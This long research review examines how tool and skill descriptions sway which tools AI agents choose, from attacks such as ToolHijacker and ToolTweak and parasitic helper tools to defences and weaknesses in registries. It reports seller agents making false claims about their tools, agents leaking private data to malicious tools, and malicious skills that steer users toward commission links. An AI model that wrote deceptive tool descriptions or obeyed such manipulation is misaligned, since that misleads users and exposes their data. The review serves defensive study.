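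One of their targets was a financial news tool that takes a company's stock symbol instead of its name. The researchers offered a second, helper tool, described as a way to look up symbols. GPT-4o could supply the symbols and use the news tool without help, yet it called the helper first whenever the helper was available. The helper could then read the user's query or change what the news tool searched for.

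The researchers built a program that writes such helpers automatically and tried it on 66 real tools from two widely used collections, LangChain and LlamaIndex. It got a helper into the workflow of at least 75% of them. This figure counts exploitable tools, so it can't be compared with the selection rates above. In the earlier version of the study, Li and colleagues also describe a helper for tidying up addresses before a restaurant search. Agents usually didn't call it when its description sounded harmless, but they did when the description ordered them to.

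Search spam has no close parallel to this. A spam page draws visitors away from the page that deserved them, while a helper of this kind leaves the popular tool in place and gets called every time someone uses that tool.

### Whether a biased choice harms the user

In many of these experiments the competing tools do the same job, so the user may lose little when wording sways the choice. If two tools return the same forecast, favoring the one with the more assertive description is unfair to the other tool's developer, but the user gets the same answer. The results partly support this. With the combined edit by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 still used at least one of the tools correctly in 80.6% of cases, compared with 81.0% when the two descriptions were identical.

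Real tools differ in price, however. The attacker in *MPMA* runs a paid server among similar ones, and Wang and colleagues estimate that such a seller could take in about $248,000 a year from web search alone. That figure is too high because its largest component contains an arithmetic error. It assumes 170,000 installations of one search server, 1% of users paying, ten calls a day each and $5 per thousand calls, which gives about $31,000 a year, not the paper's $310,250. The attacker would still have a financial motive, but on these assumptions the business would be small.

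Some tools are also built to deceive. In simulations by Mo and colleagues, the attacker's tool asked for a user's name, address and other personal details, which the agent had been told to keep private. When the attacker knew the field, the agents gave the tool nearly everything it requested. Agents running on open models still completed 97–100% of their tasks, and those running on GPT-4o-mini completed 86%. A user who judged the agent by its answers would therefore have had little reason to suspect a leak.

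Wang provides the clearest evidence on quality, having added the praise to the description of a tool that could not do the job. When the tool failed because of a numerical limit, such as a maximum file size, praise raised the rate at which nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and mini's rate from 0% to 21%. He separated numerical limits from other shortcomings only after seeing the data, so this distinction needs to be tested on new data.

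| Request | Limit of the praised tool | Limit of the other tool | Nano picked the praised tool, without → with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% → 80% |
| Search 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% → 68% |
| Book a meeting for 40 people | 5 people | 100 people | 5% → 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 people | 500 people | 0% → 20% |

Praise misled the models most when the tools were hard to compare, either because the units differed or because the praised tool fell only slightly short. When a tool lacked the region or language the user needed, neither model ever picked it, with or without praise. A seller can therefore oversell a forecast for the city the user asked about, but would struggle to sell one for a different city, at least if the description is honest about its coverage. None of these trials tested a tool whose description lied about its limits.

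So the objection holds for tools that really are interchangeable, but fails when they differ in ways their descriptions leave out or make hard to compare. These differences often include price, reliability and how the tools handle private data.

### Which results rest on older models

Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and none used the strongest models of late 2026.

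| Finding | Models behind it | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| A claim plus an instruction wins most choices | GPT-4.1, o4-mini and eight others | The same sentence raised selection on GPT-5.4-nano and -mini |
| The first tool in the list has an advantage | GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B | Confirmed on the two GPT-5.4 models, reversed on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Feedback on usage improves a description | Six models from 2025 or earlier | None in these studies |
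| Softened advertising works on most models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three others | Sales copy won on Claude Sonnet 4.6, by less than on the other models |
| Agents leak private data while finishing the task | GPT-4o-mini and three open models | None in these studies |
| Agents call unnecessary helper tools | GPT-4o and others of its time | None in these studies |

The finding that wording affects tool choice has thus held across a change of models, and ToolHijacker's descriptions also worked on GPT-5. Saha and colleagues found the same effect for skills in 2026, when agents picked the version with the reworded description 77.6% of the time. The rates differ even among models of the same age. For the same softened advertising, the rate was 22% with GPT-4o and 92% with Gemini.

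Stronger models may well avoid the worst mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini chose the useless tool less often than the smaller nano did, and a large model should be able to convert megabytes to gigabytes. But praise swayed the two models equally when both tools could do the job. Neither description then contains a mistake for a stronger model to catch, so it has to choose by wording, by list order or at random.

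## What happens when every tool seller rewrites its description

In most of the experiments so far, one seller changed its description and its rivals didn't. That can't last in a real market. If one boastful sentence wins most of an agent's choices, as Faghih and colleagues found, every seller can add it and keep improving the wording with methods like ToolTweak. The sellers' gains then largely cancel out, because an agent still picks one tool per request. Users care about whether the rewritten descriptions still help the agent find a tool that works.

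### Search optimisation as an ordinary trade

Web publishers have competed like this for decades. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing pages so that they rank higher, and many businesses pay specialists to do it. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) separates legitimate "white hat" SEO from "black hat" SEO, such as spam, which makes search worse for everyone. It uses a test from earlier work, in which an automatic rewrite is white hat if it stays faithful to the original page and keeps its quality while improving its chance of a higher rank. Google's spam policies depend more on the publisher's purpose. Under either test, the provider of a weather tool may add the word "weather" to the tool's description.

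Search engine optimisation now has a branch for AI-written answers. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced generative engine optimisation, which means rewriting a page so that a search system built on a language model gives it more space in its answers. They reported visibility gains of up to 40%, with quotations, citations and statistics among the most useful additions. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested such methods in six domains and found most of them largely ineffective. Moving a page up the list that the model reads helped much more. The results may differ partly because *GEO* counted the words an answer devoted to a page, while *C-SEO Bench* measured how early the answer cited it.

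Stronger methods have since appeared. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on questions with five competing pages each. An unaltered page had a visibility score of 20.0, about a fifth of the total. The best single method raised this to 23.4, and a model trained to read the competitors' pages and choose a combination of methods raised it to 32.6. If the five scores add up to 100, the other four pages then average about 17 each. Puerto and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as more publishers adopted a method, as expected when they compete for the same places.

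Some white-hat advice leads to false claims. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied five optimisation methods to the product descriptions of 80 fictional brands. One method was adding statistics, which Puerto and colleagues class as white hat. A checking program flagged all 80 descriptions rewritten this way for numbers that the product's specifications contradicted or did not support, but only six of the 320 rewritten by the other methods. A language model told to add statistics to a text that has none will apparently make them up. In *From Experience to Skill*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this by rejecting rewrites that stray too far from the source, but sellers would have to choose to use such a check.

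### How competing publishers imitate the winner

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues studied what authors do when they can see who ranks first but not why. They had 52 students compete on 31 queries over eight rounds. Five or six students wrote short texts for each query and earned course credit for high ranks. From the second round on, they saw the previous ranking and their rivals' texts. The ranker put exact copies last and penalised keyword stuffing.

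Students who lost gradually made their texts more like the latest winner's, for example by using a similar number of the query's words. Few winners kept first place for more than three rounds. When a new winner emerged, a program could often identify it in advance from changes in wording alone. It correctly predicted whether a losing text would win or lose the next round in 88% of cases, compared with 75% for guessing that every loser would lose again.

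Imitating the winner makes sense even for someone who knows nothing about the ranking formula. Suppose one author uses a query word twice, another uses it six times, and the second wins. If the score rises to a single best count and then falls, the best count must be more than two. The loser gains nothing by using the word less, and going beyond six is a bigger change with no evidence behind it. The smallest reasonable change is to move towards six. Raifer and colleagues proved that authors who reason this way, and who want to limit how much they could regret their choice, will move towards the last winner, while the winner changes nothing. The researchers' own ranker did not have a single peak for each feature, but the students behaved as if it did.

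Authors will also copy a bad text if it ranks first. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021) ran similar competitions but placed a text of their own first, whatever its real score. Some of these texts were very short, and some contained the query's words without answering the query. The students' texts became more like them. Economists call this herding, where people who know little copy an early choice and others then take the copies as evidence that the choice was good.

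Imitation can also reduce the information available to search. Kurland and Tennenholtz give the example of a page that covers a common topic and one found on no other page. If the page ranks too low for the common topic, its author may cut the rare one to make the page more focused, which removes that information from the collection. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that the standard principle of ranking pages by their probability of being relevant can therefore be worse than other rules once authors respond to it. They proposed that the engine sometimes swap two similarly relevant pages so that the one covering more topics ranks higher.

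Language models imitate winners too, according to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025). But repeated rewriting doesn't always make texts alike. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite documents for 20 rounds towards the features of the top-ranked ones. The similarity between competing documents barely changed in any of six domains, perhaps because the model had instructions to keep each document's facts. The documents' quality also held up in several domains. But the link between quality and the features that the ranker rewarded weakened in all six. It weakened most for web questions, where the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

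### A market of real tools

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built the closest equivalent for tools, using ten data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from Apify, an online store for programs that collect data from websites. All ten Amazon tools are described as sources of Amazon data, but some return product details, others return reviews, and one is a database of sellers' contact details.

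For each platform, the researchers chose 30 products or accounts and 12 fields, such as a product's price or an account's follower count, and wrote one question for each combination, or 360 per platform. They ran every tool on every product or account before the market opened, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four others could answer none. A buyer picking tools at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram. A buyer who picked a tool that could answer the question whenever one existed would succeed 98% and 94% of the time.

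The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer read ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters, shown in random order, and chose one tool. The tools had code names and equal prices. The buyer kept no memory between questions, so it couldn't learn from a bad choice.

Each tool also had a seller agent. In every round the seller saw all ten descriptions, how often buyers had picked each tool in the previous round, and a sheet with its own tool's original description, accepted inputs and one real output record. Its instructions gave it one objective, to be selected more often in the next round, and didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. The first round used the vendors' own descriptions, and the sellers could rewrite them before each of the next 19. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model. Five seller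 models, two buyers and two platforms made 20 markets.

Tang and colleagues measured false claims in two ways. Let *K* be the set of fields that a description says the tool returns, *E* the fields in the output record that the seller saw, and *D* the fields that the tool returned for at least half of the targets. Then, averaged over the ten tools:

unsupported claims = the number of fields in K but not in E

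overclaimed fields = the number of fields in K but not in D

Suppose a seller says its tool returns price, rating and sales rank. The sample record the seller saw shows only price and rating, and the tool returns ratings for only 10 of the 30 products. Sales rank counts as unsupported, and both rating and sales rank count as overclaimed. The unsupported count measures honesty, since the seller had seen evidence against the claim, while the overclaimed count measures accuracy.

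### How far the claims grew

In all 20 markets, sellers ended up promising more fields than the original vendors had. Tang and colleagues call this growth "toolflation". On Amazon, overclaimed fields rose from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models, and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those four models mostly added fields that appeared in their sample record, but none removed the false claims already in the vendors' text. Under Gemini, about half of the promised fields were missing from the record the seller had seen.

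Gemini 3.8 Flash also judged the claims, which could have biased the results. But a second judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed with 97% of a sample of its decisions for Amazon and 99% for Instagram.

Gemini's sellers also copied whichever descriptions were winning. The researchers measured the similarity of two descriptions by dividing the number of different words they share by the number of different words across both. If each description has 40 different words and they share 30, the score is 30/50, or 0.6. Average similarity rose from about 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the Gemini markets, while descriptions in the other markets stayed distinct. In one Amazon round, six tools' descriptions opened with the same sentence as that of the product tool they had copied.

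A false description won choices for the contact database, which could not answer any of the 360 questions and was never picked when described accurately. In round four of one market, its Gemini seller began to present it as a product tool, and Claude Code chose it ten times. It later won up to 53 choices in a round. The seller twice went back to describing it as a contact database, and each time the choices stopped until the seller resumed the false description. When the sellers ran on the other four models, the tool ended the corresponding markets with an accurate description and no customers.

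### What the buyers gained and lost

The table shows how often the chosen tool could answer the question, averaged over the last five rounds. The Amazon figures for Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Sol sellers and with Gemini sellers are each averages of three runs.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon, Claude Code buying | Amazon, Codex buying | Instagram, Claude Code buying | Instagram, Codex buying |
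|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 87% | 89% | 74% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 91% | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 83% | 89% | 92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94% | 89% | 93% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90% | 87% | 75% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 29% | 40% | 40% |
| Random choice | 28% | 28% | 35% | 35% |

Competition between sellers often helped buyers. In 11 of the 16 markets without Gemini sellers, success ended higher than with the vendors' original descriptions, and in the other five it fell by no more than seven points. The original descriptions were often vague, and listing the fields a tool returns makes it easier to choose between two capable tools. On Instagram, Claude Code's success rose from 74% to 92% when Claude wrote the descriptions. A rule against rewriting descriptions to win more calls would have prevented these gains.

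The opposite happened in the Gemini markets. Once the descriptions were nearly the same, buyers chose the first tool listed for 61–79% of questions, compared with 8–25% in the other markets. The order was random, so these choices were little better than random. This fits Wang's tests, in which the first of two identical listings had a large lead. On GPT-5.4-nano, that lead shrank by about a third when the listings were equivalent but not identical, and it disappeared when only one tool covered the region or language the user needed.

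A seller could lose customers even when buyers were no worse off. With the vendors' descriptions, the most capable Amazon tool got about 63% of the choices. It ended with 70% when Claude wrote the descriptions, but with 49% when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them, 47% with Grok, 21% with DeepSeek and 11% with Gemini. In the milder markets, the customers it lost went to other capable tools, so users hardly noticed. These shares are averages, and buyers differed widely. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the descriptions, the tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

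Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with Claude Code as the buyer, adding a sentence to the sellers' instructions that told them to describe only what their tool returns. With Gemini sellers, success over the last five rounds was 94%, compared with 41% in the same rounds without the sentence. When they instead told the sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected, success was 30%. Neither change had much effect with GPT-5.6 Sol sellers, where success stayed at 92–93%.

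So Gemini could describe its tools accurately when asked, but the vendor writes the seller's instructions and may leave out the request for accuracy. The experiment also didn't put different seller models in the same market. In a real store, one exaggerating seller might compete with nine careful ones, and it could take their customers without making the whole market useless. Buyers in the experiment had no ratings or past experience to go by, which probably made exaggeration more profitable than it would be in practice.

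### Cheap talk and the market for lemons

Tang and colleagues explain the Gemini markets with two ideas from economics. The first is cheap talk, meaning claims that the speaker can make freely and the listener can't check. These claims can still inform the listener if both want similar things, but tool sellers all want to be chosen, whatever their tools can do.

Suppose four of ten tools return a product's sales rank. If only those four sellers advertise the feature, a buyer who picks any tool advertised with it will get an answer. If three of the other six sellers advertise it too, a buyer who picks at random among the seven has a 4/7 chance, or 57%. If all ten do, the chance falls to 40%, the same as for a buyer who ignores the descriptions. Honest sellers can't solve this by advertising the feature, because their rivals can use the same words.

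The second idea comes from the economist George Akerlof, who in 1970 described a market for "lemons", or bad used cars. If half the used cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and buyers can't tell which is which, they will offer about $7,000 at most. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price drops to $4,000. Bad products drive out good ones even though buyers were willing to pay for quality.

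The experiment reproduced only the first half of this story. Good tools stopped benefiting from their quality, but prices were fixed and no tool could leave the market. The second half is plausible for real tools. If a developer is paid per call and the tool's share of calls drops from 63% to 11%, the developer loses more than 80% of the income from it and may stop maintaining it.

If every seller followed these incentives, however, all 20 markets should have ended like Gemini's. Four of the five models exaggerated only slightly, although exaggeration would have won customers for the weak tools. The vendors' own descriptions are also evidence that competition doesn't have to make descriptions useless. They came from a store where sellers already compete, yet buyers using them succeeded on 74–89% of questions. Perhaps those vendors wrote for human customers who might complain or leave.

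### Copying a page and copying a description

Participants in both the publisher competitions and the Gemini markets copied the winner, but the copies did different kinds of damage. A web page is largely the product itself, so an author who successfully imitates a good explanation of the history of Barbados gives readers a second good explanation. The web becomes less varied, but the searcher still gets an answer. A tool description is only a claim about a product, so the contact database gained none of a product tool's abilities by copying its wording.

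Deleting text also affects web pages and tool descriptions differently. When the author of a page on two topics cuts the rarer one, that information may be lost. A weather tool whose provider cuts a mention of tide tables to match more forecast requests still has the tables, but an agent looking for them may no longer find the tool.

Many web pages are more like tool descriptions than this contrast suggests. A shop's page also makes claims about goods the visitor hasn't yet seen, and such pages have the strongest commercial reason to optimise. But a shopper can read reviews or return the goods, and will usually notice if the wrong thing arrives.

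For tools, the white-hat test of staying faithful to the original therefore has to compare the new description with what the tool does when it runs. An editor can check a rewritten page against the old one, but a tool's old description may itself be wrong. Tang and colleagues ran their 20 tools 600 times to see what they did, and the runs cost $8.94.

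## Defences against search spam and which of them work for tools

Search engines always used several defences against spam. They limited how much repeated words could raise a page's ranking, trained classifiers to spot odd pages, looked for evidence outside the page, and removed some offenders by hand. Most of these measures have a counterpart for agent tools. A registry or an agent's software can clean up descriptions, filter out suspicious ones, use a model trained to resist them, leave less of the choice to the model, or give the model better evidence than the seller's description.

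### Rewriting descriptions in neutral words

BM25 reduces the gain from repeating a word without having to decide whether a page is spam. Rewriting tool descriptions in neutral language can reduce the gain from boasting in the same way. Sneh and colleagues had each agent's model rewrite every tool description in an objective style and then choose from the rewritten list. They tested this against the fixed boastful suffix and their own attack, ToolTweak. An even split would again give each tool 20% of the selections.

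| Model | Fixed suffix, before → after rewriting | ToolTweak, before → after rewriting | ToolTweak tuned against the rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 69% → 30% | 82% → 49% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% → 38% | 74% → 63% | 68% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89% → 23% | 51% → 33% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56% → 21% | 49% → 30% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% → 33% | 46% → 34% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% → 20% | 34% → 27% | 34% |

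Rewriting the descriptions removed almost all of the suffix's advantage on Grok, Gemini and Llama, and at least two thirds of it on the other models. It worked less well against ToolTweak, perhaps because ToolTweak also alters the tools' names, which the rewriting left unchanged. ToolTweak also puts some of its bias into factual claims, which can remain in an objective description. Part of the drop measured for ToolTweak is probably due to its "before" figures, which are slightly inflated because each is the best of up to ten rounds.

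ToolTweak recovered some of its advantage on every model when the attacker tuned the text against an agent that used the defence. On Qwen and Llama, it worked as well as it had with no defence.

Neutral rewriting is still worthwhile because a registry would need to rewrite each description only once, but it can't make a false description true. If the description of `sky_helper` falsely says that the tool provides a seven-day forecast, rewriting would leave that claim in place because its wording is already neutral.

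### Showing limits as fields

A registry could also show the model a list of labelled facts instead of the seller's prose. Wang tested this with pairs of tools in which only one could do the job, as in the earlier trials on numerical limits. In the trials with praise, only the tool that couldn't do the job was praised. The table shows how often each model picked the capable tool. Choosing at random would give 50%.

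| What the model saw | GPT-5.4-nano, four applications | GPT-5.4-mini, two applications |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with praise | 49% | 79% |
| Fields with praise | 75% | 75% |
| Prose without praise | 84% | 100% |
| Fields without praise | 88% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from removing the praise. Fields helped nano mainly by weakening the effect of praise, and they didn't help mini in this comparison, which Wang made after seeing the data.

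Removing praise from tool descriptions would also remove the reason to write it. Wang estimates that a full set of praise multiplies the odds of nano picking a tool by about 23. In a registry of two otherwise equal tools, if only one seller used praise, that seller would get 23/24 of the calls, or 96%, instead of half. The gain equals 92% of the seller's original half, so praise is worth writing unless it takes a great deal of effort. If both sellers used it, each would get half the calls again, despite the effort of writing it.

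Warnings and labels are less effective. In exploratory tests on five models, a "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points on four of them, but by only 3 on DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it cut the share by 12 points. Search engines can label advertisements because they sell them, but a registry usually doesn't know which of its sellers are exaggerating.

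A seller can enter a false number in a form field as easily as in neutral prose, and Wang did not test any way to verify the entries.

### Filtering out odd text

The classifier that Ntoulas and colleagues built in 2006 found 86% of spam pages from simple features of their text. For tools, researchers have mostly tried perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* words:

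perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum, over all words, of ln P(word, given the words before it))

If the model gives each of four words a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If one of those probabilities drops to 1/10,000, the perplexity rises to 56. A windowed version scores short runs of words separately and flags the whole text if any run's perplexity is too high.

Shi and colleagues tested both versions of the defence on descriptions from ToolHijacker, their attack on retrieval and selection. They used 100 honest descriptions to choose a threshold meant to keep false alarms low. In each of two catalogues, they then looked for seven tools crafted with each version of the attack.

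| Catalogue | Attack version | Missed by perplexity | Missed by windowed perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 tools | Gradient-free | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 199 tools | Gradient-based | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 9,650 tools | Gradient-free | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 9,650 tools | Gradient-based | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

The windowed check missed 22 of the 28 descriptions and the plain check missed 27, though these samples are too small to give exact rates. In the larger catalogue, the windowed check also flagged 3% of the honest tools, or about 290. Even for the gradient-based attack, a reviewer would have to read about 145 honest descriptions for each crafted one.

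Sneh and colleagues found a more basic problem with filtering out odd text. ToolTweak's descriptions had lower perplexity on average than the originals, meaning they were more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely. A filter for odd text would therefore tend to flag honest sellers. The crafted descriptions were usually much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. Sneh and colleagues did not build a filter using both measures, and penalising long descriptions would also penalise sellers who explain their tools carefully.

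Web spam was easier for the classifier to detect because much of it in 2004 consisted of repetition and random words, whereas a crafted tool description may be a fluent paragraph about the right topic.

### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

Training rankers on attacked pages made them partly resistant to synonym swaps, and certified robustness covers only that kind of edit. The nearest equivalent for language models is training against prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions meant to take over the model. StruQ separates trusted instructions from untrusted data in the input and trains the model to obey only the trusted instructions. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to injected text so that it learns to prefer the safe ones.

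StruQ and SecAlign did little to stop ToolHijacker. Shi and colleagues report that agents still picked the crafted tool for 93–100% of requests with StruQ and 87–97% with SecAlign, depending on the catalogue and the version of the attack. They also tried known-answer detection, which missed all 28 crafted descriptions. This method gives the model a simple test instruction followed by the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails to carry out the instruction.

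Shi and colleagues attribute these failures to the absence of obvious commands in ToolHijacker's text. Better training may not remove another difficulty. A model can safely ignore an order in an email it is summarising, but it can't ignore tool descriptions when its job is to compare them. Such training should work better against blunt commands to use a tool than against persuasion.

Later work has had more success with a related problem. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) deals with descriptions that influence how an agent uses other tools, as with helpers that attach themselves to a popular tool. Five existing defences, including warnings in the prompt and filters for irrelevant tools, left attack success rates high. The paper's method, Tool-Guard, has the agent plan in isolation so that a poisoned description can't reach the tool it targets. It cut the success rate to a negligible level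 and remained effective against attacks adapted to it. This is promising for helper tools, but it probably does less against a tool whose own description merely praises it, because the agent still has to read that description to judge the tool.

### Choosing at random among capable tools

If several tools can do the job, the agent's software can let the model decide which ones qualify and then pick one of them by chance. Blankenstein and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, as the filter. Two figures describe how well it worked:

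precision = capable tools kept / all tools kept

recall = capable tools kept / all capable tools

Across 1,000 requests, the filter's precision was 99.6% and its recall 88.6%. Almost every tool it kept was capable of handling the request, but it dropped about one capable tool in nine. When only two tools were capable, it returned exactly those two for 54% of requests. In the three groups of tools for which Blankenstein and colleagues show GPT-4.1 mini's choices, the tools' shares of calls became nearly even, except that one weather tool still got too few.

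Nobody had manipulated the descriptions in that test. The filter reads the same text as any other model, so a false claim about what a tool can do could get it into the draw. A random draw also rewards sellers for publishing more tools. If one seller owns four of the five tools that pass the filter, it gets 80% of the calls. Drawing a seller first and then one of its tools would fix this, as long as each seller has only one account.

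Users may lose a little quality even when every claim is true. Tang and colleagues, who built the market of real data tools, found that the best two Amazon tools could answer 92% and 83% of the questions. Picking one of the two at random would succeed 87.5% of the time. If false claims got all ten tools through the filter, a random pick would succeed 28% of the time.

Shuffling the list is simpler. It removes any lasting advantage of a high place on the list, whether a model favours the first place or the second. But it doesn't remove the model's bias, and in the Gemini markets it only made the buyers' choices close to random. If retrieval has sorted the tools by relevance, shuffling also discards that information.

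### What a publisher's identity costs

Google's rule against doorway pages deals with one owner who runs many sites. The equivalent for tools is a limit on entries per publisher, which halved ToolFlood's success when all its tools came from one account. Jawad and Brunel say such limits work only if a publisher's identity is hard to fake.

Publishing an entry costs little in most open catalogues. Publishers on the official MCP Registry, Smithery, Glama, mcp.so and OpenAI's GPT Store reportedly need at most a free GitHub account, a cheap domain name or a builder account. By default, these catalogues do not vet publishers' identities, limit the number of entries or review content before publication. They act on abuse afterwards, typically once an agent has already used the entry.

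Catalogues that verify publishers and review submissions are harder to flood, but attackers can steal a verified identity. Jawad and Brunel give two examples from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. In September 2025, a self-spreading program used stolen logins to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their real owners' names. In May 2026, attackers took over the TanStack project's release system and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all with valid proof of origin. These examples don't establish how often verified identities are misused.

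A signature proves who published a description and that nobody has altered it since. Pinning goes further by having the agent's software store a fingerprint of the description the user approved and ask for approval again if the text changes. This matters because, as Shi and colleagues note, an MCP server can change a tool's description after the agent has approved it. Neither measure catches a description that was misleading from the start. The official MCP Registry could not currently sign tool descriptions because, according to Kraishan, its records contain none.

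### Records of what a tool does

The lasting improvement in web search came from using evidence that publishers did not write themselves, such as links from other sites. TrustRank and Penguin were attempts to keep that evidence reliable. A tool registry can get better evidence than links by running the tools.

Tang and colleagues did this for the 20 tools in their experiment, using inputs written by hand to switch on every optional output. They then checked each result with fixed rules rather than a language model. The identifier had to match the product or account, and a field counted only if it held the right kind of value, such as a whole number for a follower count. They retried each failed run once. They suggest that a platform show such records next to each description, though they did not test whether this would help buyers.

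Economic theory gives a reason to expect sellers to publish verified success rates by choice. Suppose four weather tools succeed on 90%, 70%, 50% and 20% of requests, and each seller can choose to publish its tool's verified rate. If nobody does, a buyer expects the average, 57.5%, so the sellers of the best two tools gain by publishing. The average for the remaining tools then falls to 35%, so the third seller publishes too, and a buyer can infer that the last tool is the worst. Claims that nobody can check wouldn't start this process.

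The test runs cost about 1.5 cents each, or 45 cents per tool. Testing all 1.3 million tools listed across 17 marketplaces once would cost about $590,000, not counting the work of writing inputs. A registry could spend far less by testing only tools that get real traffic. It could also compare each description with a single sample output. Within three rewrites, claims that contradicted the sample became more common in all four Gemini markets than they ever were in the other markets. This happened no later than the round in which buyers' success first fell.

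Not every tool is safe to test this way. A registry can check a weather forecast against the weather, but it would need test accounts for a tool that sends money or deletes files. A provider might also detect the test and behave well only during it, as cloaked web pages did for crawlers. A correct answer also doesn't show what else the tool did. Silverfort's mail and calendar skill worked properly while it sent the user's name to the researchers.

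Usage records are cheaper to collect but easier to distort, because sellers can call their own tools. Charging per call doesn't make the records reliable if the seller gets most of the money back. At $5 per thousand calls, 20,000 calls cost $100, but if the registry keeps a 20% commission and the rest goes to the seller, the seller loses only $20. Real usage can also mislead. If a boastful description persuades agents to call a tool, the tool's usage rises and the boast appears to have been right. It would be better to record whether each call returned what the user asked for, or whether the agent had to try another tool afterwards.

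### What ClawHub's screening catches

ClawHub's screening has had the most public test. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the marketplace's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. After researchers published such findings in February 2026, ClawHub began screening new skills with VirusTotal, which combines many malware scanners, and with its own ClawScan. It also began blocking downloads of skills that they flagged as malicious.

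Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed programs that steal data from Mac computers, and a third delivered similar malware. ClawHub deleted all five after the report, and OpenClaw banned the accounts. On 1 June, OpenClaw announced a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, which will help to document what each skill does and whose analysis tool will check all skills. Unit 42's count does not show how often ClawHub's checks fail, and Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against these threats.

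One of the five is close to ordinary search spam. A skill called money-radar offered to compare banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from a website and instructed the agent to always use the list's links, which earned the publisher commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time without editing the skill. A malware scanner would find little, because the agent follows the skill's written instructions and the harm is biased advice.

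ClawHub's scanners look for malicious code and instructions. None of the checks Unit 42 describes compares a skill's claims with its rivals' or assesses whether the skill deserves its rank. NVIDIA's documentation could come closer to doing this if it records what skills do when they run, rather than just restating what their publishers wrote.

### One operator or many

Google could act against spam because it controlled most of the steps between a query and a click. With tools, control of the equivalent steps is split among several parties.

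| Task | Web search | Agent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a copy of the text | The search engine | Often only the provider, whose server sends it to the agent |
| Ranking | The search engine | A marketplace, then the agent's software, then the language model |
| Seeing what happens after the choice | The engine sees clicks and quick returns to the results | The agent's software, and the platform if the tool runs there |
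| Demoting an offender | The engine, for all its users at once | Each registry, for its own listings only |
| Reviewing by hand | The engine's staff | Staff at catalogues that review entries, or nobody |

Click data gave search engines an easy way to test quality, since a person who returns to the results within seconds has probably not found what they wanted. An agent's behaviour is a weaker signal, because it may try another tool after an error but not after a plausible wrong answer.

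A platform that hosts tools can see more than a search engine could, because it has the tools' inputs, outputs and errors. It can check whether a tool described as returning prices does so. Apify, the store used in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, runs its tools itself. The official MCP Registry only describes servers that run elsewhere, so it doesn't have this data. Registries could build a similar record if agents' software reported failures to them, but the reports would contain details of users' requests, and sellers could send false reports about their rivals.

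Demotion is also weaker for tools. When Google lowered J. C. Penney's rank, the change reached everyone who used Google. A registry that removes a tool cannot control copies in other registries or on users' machines. It may also have less reason to act than Google did, because a large catalogue looks attractive and a spam listing does the registry little harm.

### The cost of a wrong choice

A searcher who opens a useless page loses a few seconds, but an agent that picks a bad tool may give it a home address, a private document or access to an account before anyone notices. The danger is greater with skills, because an installed skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, as Unit 42 warns. One of the five skills Unit 42 found had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet.

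A defence that is good enough for search may be too weak for tools. Suppose it cuts the share of bad choices from 30% to 3%. Someone who makes 20 searches a day would land on a bad page about once every two days and hardly notice. An agent that makes 200 calls a day would still make six bad ones, and a single one could do serious damage.

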